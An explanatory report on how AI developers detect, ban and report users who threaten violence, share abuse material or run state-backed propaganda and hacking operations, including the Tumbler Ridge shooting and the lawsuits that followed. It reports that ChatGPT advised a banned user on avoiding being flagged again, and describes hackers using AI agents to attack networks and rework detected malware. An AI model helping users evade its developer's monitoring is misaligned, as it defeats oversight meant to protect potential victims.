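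The San Francisco user told Claude on Friday 14 August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Amodei in his sights. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to Brinsa, who draws on the Standard's reporting. A spokesperson said the company's safeguards had worked as intended. The user told the Standard he had not been serious, and by early September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. It is not known when an Anthropic employee first read the message, so the delay could have been due to slow detection over a weekend or to deliberation.

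A fourth case may belong on the list. In San Antonio, police arrested a 22-year-old man over queries from 11 August in "an Anthropic AI chat" about shooting at a nearby elementary school. He faces a felony charge and $250,000 bail, according to WBAP's *Man Arrested After AI Chats Detail Alleged Plan To ‘Shoot Up Kids’* (2026). The FBI alerted the local police, but Tom's Hardware does not report who alerted the FBI. Anthropic is an obvious possibility, but someone who knew the man could also have sent the tip.

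In two of the three confirmed cases, the user had threatened Anthropic itself. Such threats may be especially likely to be referred because the company's security team looks for them. Boguslaw, a strong critic of this work, quotes Anthropic's description of a "person-of-interest process" that tracks concerning behaviour over time. He also writes that the company now routinely reports threats to police departments across the country. If so, the public cases are a small part of the total. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it leaves out referrals the company makes on its own initiative.

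### How many users OpenAI refers

OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year at the time of the 2025 meeting, according to Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal. The company reported referring over 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would refer more than 800 a year, at least 25 times as many as before.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from people familiar with the matter and OpenAI may have counted differently when it produced the second. But neither a change in counting nor a growing number of users seems likely to explain a rise of this size. Looser criteria, wider detection or both probably explain most of it. The timing fits, since OpenAI revised its criteria between the two figures and also promised Canada that it would periodically reassess the thresholds of its automated systems.

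Rijo points out that OpenAI published the larger figure without the countries or agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, or the proportion of cases in which the user had threatened a specific person. OpenAI wrote that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support. One was about the Brazilian farmer, who was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, before the quarter began, so the referral that led to his arrest cannot be one of the 200.

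Emergency requests from the police also concern possible death or serious injury. OpenAI received ten between July and December 2025 and disclosed data in response to one of them, about a single account. The report does not explain why OpenAI disclosed no data for the other nine. Some may have named accounts that OpenAI could not find, and others may have failed to show an emergency. OpenAI disclosed data more often when requests were backed by legal process, doing so for 62 of 75 requests for content and 146 of 224 for other records. By the summer of 2026, then, when someone might be in danger, the police were much more likely to learn of a ChatGPT user through a referral from OpenAI than through a request of their own.

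### Reports of child sexual abuse material

A reviewer considering a violent threat has to predict what the user will do. A report of child sexual abuse material depends mainly on whether the material, or evidence that a child is in danger, is on the service. It does not require imminent harm or signs that the user is planning anything else.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children reviews these reports and sends them to law enforcement agencies. According to OpenAI, a report may include the illegal content and information about the user and the child. This can be more than the police receive in a referral over violence.

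OpenAI says it reported 126,226 pieces of content in the first half of 2026, almost one for each report it sent. Neither total is a count of offenders, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image, and it counts supplemental reports too. If the two rates are comparable, it files roughly 300 of these reports for every referral to the police.

At this volume, small improvements in detection save reviewers a lot of work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new image classifier, developed with the National Center. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests the classifier flagged 48 per cent fewer images than existing detection at OpenAI's partners while finding the same number of abusive ones. Each flagged image was therefore about twice as likely to be abusive. The article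 does not give the number of innocent images still flagged.

OpenAI also began warning users who ask ChatGPT to produce such material. The warning directs them to specialist support, and they lose access for 24 hours. Repeated violations lead to a permanent ban. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents these measures together with support for police investigators, so the company is now supplying tools to some of the agencies that receive its reports.

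### Intelligence on state-backed operations

OpenAI's test for violence is poorly suited to hacking groups and propaganda networks. The fake think-tank that the company exposed in October 2026 posed no imminent risk of physical harm, but OpenAI still informed the authorities. In such cases, the decision depends on what investigators have established about the operation and who they think is behind it.

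An agency can act on indicators without knowing the name of anyone involved, whereas a referral over a violent threat is useless unless the police can find the person who wrote it. The distinction is less clear when an investigation identifies an individual, such as a freelance propagandist or a consultant working for a foreign intelligence service. Information about the operation is then also information about a user, who may live under a different government from the one that receives the information.

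## The developers' case for banning state-linked accounts and publishing the findings

Anyone planning a propaganda campaign or a computer break-in has to prepare a plan, a list of targets, some code and perhaps a budget. If they use a chatbot for this work, the developer can read it before anyone has posted a message or attacked a computer, when even the intended victim has nothing to notice. This chance to detect the activity early is the case for finding and closing the accounts. Developers also have a reason to publish their findings, because the targets, social networks and rival AI companies often have no other way to learn about them.

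OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes plans at this stage. One user had ties to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, which would use local agents and large public events as well as online posts. Other prompts outlined options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests there. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

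OpenAI looked for activity in Africa that matched these proposals and could not identify any. The ban may have come in time to stop the plan, but it is also possible that no client paid for it or that the work continued undetected. Developers can rarely prove that they stopped a plan, even when they can prove that they saw it early, because the absence of an operation doesn't show what prevented it.

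A developer can also see more of an operation than a target can. OpenAI banned a few accounts, probably run from China, that drafted English emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. A recipient would have seen only a message from an unfamiliar company, but OpenAI could see that the operators wrote their instructions in the simplified characters used in mainland China. They had also asked about individual Americans, the locations of federal buildings and face-swapping software.

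A company that recognises a state hacker among its customers and leaves the account open is knowingly supplying a tool for the next attack. That is true even if the hacker could find a similar tool elsewhere and, as critics suspect, a ban has little lasting effect on a state agency.

### China's "cyber special operations"

In mid-October 2025 ChatGPT refused a user's request for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. Under the plan, operators would spread negative comments about her and accuse her of far-right leanings. They would pose as foreign residents of Japan and email politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger over the cost of living and American tariffs, and post cheerful descriptions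 of life in Inner Mongolia.

At the end of the month the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way. The campaign had much the same themes as before, but without Inner Mongolia. The report listed hashtags that the operators had launched, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for that hashtag and found small numbers of posts from late October onwards on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art site Pixiv. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about the tariffs. OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced them, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT after it refused to help.

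If OpenAI had banned the account when the model refused, it would never have seen the status report. Developers cite two aims in their case for bans and publication, which are to understand an operation and to stop helping it. These aims conflicted here, because the first was a reason to let the account run for a while and the second was a reason to close it at once.

OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly polished regular reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against opponents at home and abroad, especially critics of the Chinese Communist Party. One draft mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, and others referred to equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI infers from this that the operations had at least hundreds of staff. The drafts also described thousands of accounts, many of them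 fake, on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms.

The user mentioned over 100 tactics, some far from ordinary propaganda. Operators had falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, using a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. They had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. According to the user, some had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that his or her public statements had broken the law. Others had forged US county court documents to try to get a social network to remove content, but did not follow through.

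Officials can exaggerate in such reports, so OpenAI compared the claims with what it could find in public:

| The user's claim | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag against Takaichi | The hashtag, on several platforms, from late October 2025 |
| They spread a false report of Jie Lijian's death | A Voice of America article from 2023 about such a campaign, and an X account calling itself his funeral committee |
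| They got Hui Bo's account restricted and created imitations of it | A restriction on his X account, and several other accounts with his name and picture |
| They impersonated dissidents on Bluesky in advance | Five accounts resembling Hui Bo's, all created on 5 December 2024 |
| They built a website exposing dissidents' personal details | A site with the same unusual title, which OpenAI had linked to Chinese operators in May 2024 |

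The hashtag is the strongest of these matches because it was rare and new, and the user's draft led OpenAI to it, whereas anyone could have read about the false obituary in 2023 or the website in 2024. The matches make it likely that the user had inside knowledge of the operations. They do not confirm the staffing figures, which come only from the user, and OpenAI writes that it can neither prove nor disprove everything in the reports.

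Very few people saw the campaign against Takaichi. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, by the user's count, so OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign. The wider effort did little better. The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3 per cent) received over 300 shares or comments.

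View counts are a poor measure of harassment, however, because someone impersonating an immigration official needs to reach only the person being targeted. In the reports, the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI takes these claims seriously although it could not confirm them. Targeted dissidents also have the most to gain from publication, since those who have read about the impersonation can check whether the next official who contacts them is real.

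### Russian espionage: GTG-20006

Hacking is a harder test of the argument, because a developer may not notice a group until it is already stealing data. One example is GTG-20006, the group that broke into hotel Wi-Fi companies. Anthropic judges that the group's methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It considers this consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

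Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or listed in its plans. Most were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking that software apart. From this it learned who supplied the manufacturer and what the manufacturer had not yet announced.

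It also took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military college. It took over WhatsApp accounts and exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian, targeting at least two former high-ranking Ukrainian officials. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

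The group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its human members mostly stepped in to adjust the AI agents' instructions. The group also automatically reworked malware that had been detected, which weakens an old defence. Security companies used to slow such groups down by publishing new detection rules, which forced the attackers to spend time on new tools. If agents can rebuild the tools faster than defenders can write the rules, the burden shifts to the defenders. Anthropic qualifies this with "at least in theory", and it gives no measurement of how often the group outpaced defenders.

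The operation was plainly already under way when Anthropic caught it, but Anthropic had the advantage of seeing many of the victims at once. The prosecutor's office and the drone maker could each find signs of a break-in on their own systems, but neither had much reason to suspect that the same people had stolen from an agency in North Africa. Hotel guests whose traffic the group had redirected might have noticed nothing. Anthropic could see the target lists, the tools and some of the stolen data in one place, and it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

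An AI developer may see more of an operation than anyone else without being the first to expose a given part of it. For example, Microsoft reported on the hotel Wi-Fi method two months before Anthropic published its account.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture than the threat reports. It covers 832 of the hacking accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026. These belonged to criminals and other attackers as well as state-linked hackers, and the paper does not give separate results for each group.

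The Anthropic researchers summarized each account's activity, identified the hacking techniques in it, and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives security teams common terms for describing attacks. They recorded 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from scouting a target to doing damage.

| What users had the model help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
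|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security measures | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to develop malware, which an attacker can do before attacking anyone. This is the best numerical support for the early-visibility argument, because it suggests that the developer often has a chance to see an attack while someone is still building it. The figures don't establish how long that chance lasts, because the study counts a data-stealing program the same way whether the user wrote it months before a break-in or during one.

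Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They added together ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the harm that followed or could have followed. They did not multiply the ratings because a zero for one would then cancel the others. Someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still receives a substantial score, and so may a beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident. This suits a company that wants to find attackers early. A high score is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not predict that an attack will succeed.

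The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The stage of the attack was a better indicator of risk. The 54 accounts that used AI to move through a network had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample.

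Counting the techniques an attacker uses can also miss the most serious attackers. The suspected state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, yet it received the maximum score of 100. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out successive stages of the attack. A developer that can see the whole sequence can recognise this more easily than a victim who finds a few of the techniques in a log file.

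The rise from 33 to 56 per cent is less reliable than it looks. The researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify, which may favour the busiest users. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers during the year, their share of the sample would have grown even if hackers' behaviour had not changed. The researchers also claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but percentages from a selected sample cannot establish that. In its shorter summary, Anthropic more carefully calls the evidence "consistent with" AI making attackers a greater threat.

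### What Google and Microsoft report

Google and Microsoft can compare the use of their AI services with what their security teams find on victims' computers. Google's threat analysts published four editions of their AI report in 2026. In the February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they wrote that they wanted to identify "early indicators" of new methods. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, citing that edition, reported that state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had come to rely on language models as "essential tools" for researching and targeting victims.

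Google Threat Intelligence Group said its May edition drew on Gemini, independent research and break-ins investigated by Google's subsidiary Mandiant. The edition included the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw before the software's maker has a fix. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" this. The caution is sensible because Google cannot prove that it prevented the attack, just as OpenAI cannot prove it stopped anything in Africa. Google credits "proactive counter discovery", which is broader than monitoring Gemini accounts, so the case supports looking for attackers early more than it supports any one way of doing so.

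By September, developers had less time to discover attacks early. CyberInsider reported that a financially motivated attacker had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details in less than six hours. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* noted that many of the actors in the same edition had direct ties to America's geopolitical adversaries. Detecting an attack in preparation helps only if somebody can act before the preparation is over. When that takes only a few hours, a reviewer who opens the file the next morning is too late, so the developer has to depend on systems that can block accounts automatically.

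Google said it had disabled accounts and other assets behind several of these campaigns and used the findings to improve its models' safeguards, according to SecurityBrief. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that people could now assume "all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". In the latest edition, published on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly deploying several AI agents that work together autonomously.

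Microsoft's latest Digital Defense Report (2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) summarises its findings on states. Some Chinese groups use AI to look for software flaws, or for advice on exploiting them. Russian groups use AI-written tools to work faster and on a larger scale. North Korea's remote IT workers use AI to invent identities and keep their access to employers, while other North Korean groups write malware with it. North Korean use has changed considerably since 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI found the country's hackers drafting phishing text and reading up on known flaws.

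Some of Microsoft's figures cover attacks in general, so they are weaker evidence about AI. Attackers got in by phishing in 23 per cent of the intrusions Microsoft investigated, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine says AI-written messages are probably part of the reason, but it also reports that the share Microsoft attributes to social engineering overall fell from 15 to 7 per cent. Since AI should help with most kinds of deception, AI alone does not easily explain both trends. Microsoft's researchers write that attackers are using old methods at greater speed and scale.

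State hackers who want the most capable models have to accept some risk of discovery, which helps explain why they use services they know are monitored. In a test on a simulated company network with no defenders, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took control of the whole network through a chain of 32 steps. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models, which a hacker can run privately, are seven months behind closed ones at organising such attacks. This short lead also limits the developers' case, because monitoring a particular level of ability is most useful for a matter of months, until hackers can get it from a model that nobody monitors.

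### Why developers publish what they find

Anthropic writes that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. It hopes to help other developers recognise similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. OpenAI likewise addresses its reports to "our industry, and wider society". A developer could instead ban state-linked accounts and share the details only privately with other security teams, which would prevent operators from learning about its methods through published reports.

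Publishing findings can warn people who don't receive bulletins through private channels, such as dissidents, newspaper editors and hotel guests. Those channels mostly connect companies and authorities. In one case OpenAI traced pro-Russian articles, some under the byline Manuel Godsin, that an operation had placed on African news sites. Because OpenAI published the name, any editor can search an archive for it, including editors OpenAI would not have thought to contact.

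Investigators can also build on published findings. In August 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, a large Chinese propaganda network, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and released technical indicators. OpenAI exposed the website about dissidents in May 2024 and connected it to Spamouflage. When the user behind the "cyber special operations" reports described such a site more than a year later, investigators could recognise it. They also noticed that the campaign against Takaichi used Blogspot and Pixiv, which Meta had reported Spamouflage using. If both companies had kept their findings private, the later investigators would have had less to compare, and outsiders could not have checked the comparison.

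Public debate about how dangerous AI is would also be distorted if developers didn't publish their findings. Outsiders can't see how the accounts use AI, so they would have to rely on rumours or the claims of companies selling security products. The reports contain reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence. The Rybar user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827. This suggests that the size of the audience mattered more than the AI's writing. Without publication, people worried about AI propaganda might focus too much on the text and not enough on the accounts that spread it.

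This reasoning assumes that the published findings are accurate, and outsiders can check only some of them. Publication is also slow. OpenAI published its account of the campaign against Takaichi on 25 February 2026, about four months after the first posts. That was soon enough to help researchers and future targets, but too late to warn Japanese readers while the hashtag was new.

Anthropic gave some results from the 832-account study to Verizon, an American telecoms company, for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Anthropic is also discussing with MITRE how to describe attacks that an AI agent organises in the ATT&CK catalogue, which has no entries for them. A security team can search its records for something only after people in the field have agreed on what to call it, and a company that kept its observations private could not contribute to that agreement.

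### Microsoft's lawsuit against resellers

Banning an account does little when it belongs to an innocent customer. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reported that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service. The culprits had collected keys exposed on public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, altered the services and resold access, along with detailed instructions for making sexual images, including images of celebrities made without their consent.

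In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten defendants in a federal court in Virginia over the resale of access obtained with stolen keys. Microsoft could cancel the keys, but the sellers could collect new ones. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected to the group. The case involved no state, but it is relevant to state-linked misuse because resold access could hide a government's hackers just as well.

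Microsoft said that the seizure also helped it investigate further. According to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*, some members began blaming one another after the court unsealed the documents in January 2025, and others posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February, Microsoft publicly named some of the people it held responsible and announced that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

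Microsoft alleges in its complaint that one defendant, who appears to live in Hong Kong, had built a similar system around Google's cloud with what look like stolen Google keys. Microsoft could not have blocked that system by changing its own service, but a court can order measures against a person or website regardless of which company's model is involved. However, Microsoft filed the suit about five months after discovering the misuse, so a lawsuit is better suited to a business with customers and a website than to a hacking group that discards its accounts after a day.

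## The case for reporting more users to the police

Victims' families, Canadian politicians and some of OpenAI's investigators want developers to refer more users to the police. They argue that once staff have read a credible threat of violence and judged it serious enough for a ban, the developer should report it, because a ban cannot stop someone who already has a gun.

This argument only requires reviewers to recognise that a conversation may be dangerous, not to be good at predicting violence. The police can then find out what a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns guns or whether a teacher is also worried. The developer would not have to read more private conversations, because the argument is about those its staff have already read.

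### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had been writing about gun violence for several days, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Reviewers found that she had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company banned the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to refer her to the police. Some thought she might attack real people and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI says it had not seen the credible and imminent planning that its criteria then required.

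She may have come closer to meeting those criteria than this suggests. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that the banned account had discussed an attack on a well-known shopping mall. If that is right, she had named a real target, though not the one she later attacked.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

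This sequence is some of the best evidence for reporting more users. When a company bans a user without a referral, the user learns that the company is watching and can be more careful next time, but parents, teachers and police aren't told. The first flag may therefore be the best chance anyone gets to intervene.

British Columbia's claim that a referral would have prevented the shooting is much harder to establish. The police would have had eight months to act, but the report might have pointed them to a mall. OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The company also lists police officers, mental-health providers and school officials in British Columbia among the relevant witnesses, which suggests that some of them already knew about her. A warning from OpenAI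 might have added little to what they knew, or it might have prompted them to act.

Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. They called the meeting "disappointing", according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*, a news report reposted on a forum. O'Leary wrote in a letter afterwards that the ministers had asked for direct contacts between the company and Canadian police, and that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account.

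In April, Altman published a letter of apology in the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported that David Eby, premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

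### The disagreement inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff were already divided over referrals in general. At the meeting on referral criteria in the summer of 2025, investigators pressed the company to contact the police far more often. The legal team wanted to give users more privacy, reportedly echoing views that Altman had expressed internally. According to Mint, the company warned that too many referrals could also cause harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced.

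The case of the Texas teenager whom OpenAI did not report shows why the investigators were frustrated. Besides the map of his school and the pictures of himself with a gun, he had uploaded photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. If they were pupils at his school, the police could have warned their families. A fantasy about a real building and real people is not clearly less dangerous than the apparent plan that led OpenAI to refer the Tennessee student.

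Van Rootselaar and the Texas teenager had both written at length about shootings and alarmed some OpenAI staff. She killed eight people, while he has not committed any violence that employees know of. Supporters of more referrals can argue that OpenAI should have reported both, because staff could not tell which of them would act, and an unnecessary police visit that could frighten a family is much less serious than a missed warning that could lead to deaths.

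Edelson, the law firm that now represents many of the Tumbler Ridge families, raised this point before it sued. Its *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* asked whether OpenAI's policies had accounted for the risk of not reporting or only for the risk of reporting too much. The firm was advertising for clients, but the question is fair. The answer partly depends on how many harmless users the police would visit for each attack they prevented, and two cases chosen after the event can't show that ratio.

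Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reports. He told NPR that Tumbler Ridge shows the "moral hazard" of leaving authority over safety to a company like OpenAI. Marple is a harsh critic of his former employer and probably did not see the June 2025 debate, but his objection doesn't depend on inside knowledge of this case. A company that makes a bad decision about a referral does not bear most of the consequences, and outsiders may never learn about the decision.

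The investigators seem to have won much of the argument about how many users to report, since OpenAI now refers far more users to the police than it did then. The remaining dispute is more about who should decide whether to report a user, and whether a company that fails to report one should be liable.

### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026. Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school district have also sued, and the total number of suits had reached 41 by November. The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school.

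The plaintiffs' two main claims are that OpenAI was negligent because it did not warn the police, and that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged violent thoughts when it should have challenged them. The second claim could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to report anyone.

| Issue | The plaintiffs' position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| The June 2025 review | Two employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities | The threat did not meet the threshold for a referral |
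| Duty to warn | OpenAI had a duty like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone | Neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |
| ChatGPT's replies | The product was defective | ChatGPT is an online service, not a tangible product, and the First Amendment protects its conversations |
| Where to hold the trial | California, where nearly everyone who handled the account was based | British Columbia, where most witnesses and much of the evidence are |

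The First Amendment to the US constitution protects free speech. OpenAI compares chatbot conversations to books and video games, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). This comparison seems to answer the complaint about what ChatGPT wrote better than it answers the complaint that OpenAI's staff did not call the police.

The two sides also disagree about who made the decision. The September complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral, but that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled them. His team handles public relations and politics. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. Kwon says the investigators and the legal department report to him, and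 that public relations played no part.

This affects what should be done as well as who is to blame. If the staff applied a strict threshold in good faith, the looser criteria OpenAI has since adopted may fix much of the problem. If executives overruled trained investigators to protect the company's image, they could do so again under any criteria, and the case for taking the decision away from them would be stronger.

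Outsiders may soon be able to judge how specific Van Rootselaar's threats were in June 2025. On 3 December 2026 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions, including of instructions for making weapons. She set 8 December for the release. Unlike the reviewers, anyone reading the conversations now will know what happened next.

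Corley's order does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. The company's motion to dismiss the lawsuits was still pending in early December, and she had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on its request to move them to British Columbia. In a lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. That defence is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because staff had read the conversations and discussed whether to call the police.

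### The referral of Darren Zhou

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in Florida, began telling ChatGPT about his former girlfriend in March 2026, after their six-month relationship ended. He wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month, and described waiting outside her gym with flowers, then shooting her and himself if she refused to take him back. According to the arrest affidavit, quoted in ABC Color's *Condenan a un hombre en Florida que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato* (2026), he also said he was tracking her schedule and had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun.

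OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI, which passed the case to the Palm Beach County sheriff six days before Zhou's arrest on 29 May. NDTV's *Ex-Goldman Sachs Analyst Told ChatGPT He Wanted To Kill His Ex-Girlfriend* says that the FBI also gave local investigators two months of his chat history. Police received much less in the San Francisco case, where Anthropic would not show them the messages. A deputy who read Zhou's conversations concluded that they were more than expressions of anger, because the threats and plans had become increasingly specific.

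The woman already knew that Zhou was harassing her. He kept contacting her from new numbers after she blocked him, and some of his messages were threatening. But she did not report them at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. Deputies checked on her and compared her screenshots with the ChatGPT records. The screenshots showed that Zhou was really pursuing her, and the records showed how far he said he might go.

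On 13 August Zhou pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communications device. The judge withheld adjudication, so Zhou has no felony conviction, and put him on probation for eight years. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, attend a programme for domestic abusers and stay away from firearms, according to Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. His former girlfriend agreed to the deal.

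Nobody can know whether Zhou would have killed her, but the referral gave the police good reason to check on her and led to restrictions on him that a ban could not have imposed. The case is weaker evidence for lowering the threshold for referral, because Zhou named his target and described a method, a place and a deadline, which should have met even strict criteria. Cases like the Texas teenager's, where the user presents the violence as fantasy, are harder.

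### The comparison with a therapist's duty to warn

Therapists faced a similar conflict between confidentiality and safety long before chatbots. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

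In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine by the standards of the profession, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking another step. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

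Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school in Tumbler Ridge, relies on this duty in his lawsuit. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. According to Corley's order, she had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. People may confide in a chatbot for some of the reasons they confide in a therapist, and in either case they may tell no one else about a threat. OpenAI's reply that it has no licence may be enough to defeat the legal claim, but a person without a licence can also have good moral reason to pass on a credible threat.

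The more serious difference is that a therapist knows the person better. A therapist chooses to treat a limited number of patients, meets them repeatedly and can ask what they meant. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers usually read a conversation because software has flagged it. They may not know whether the user is a novelist, has a history of violence or even gave a real name. They can't see the user's face or schedule a follow-up appointment.

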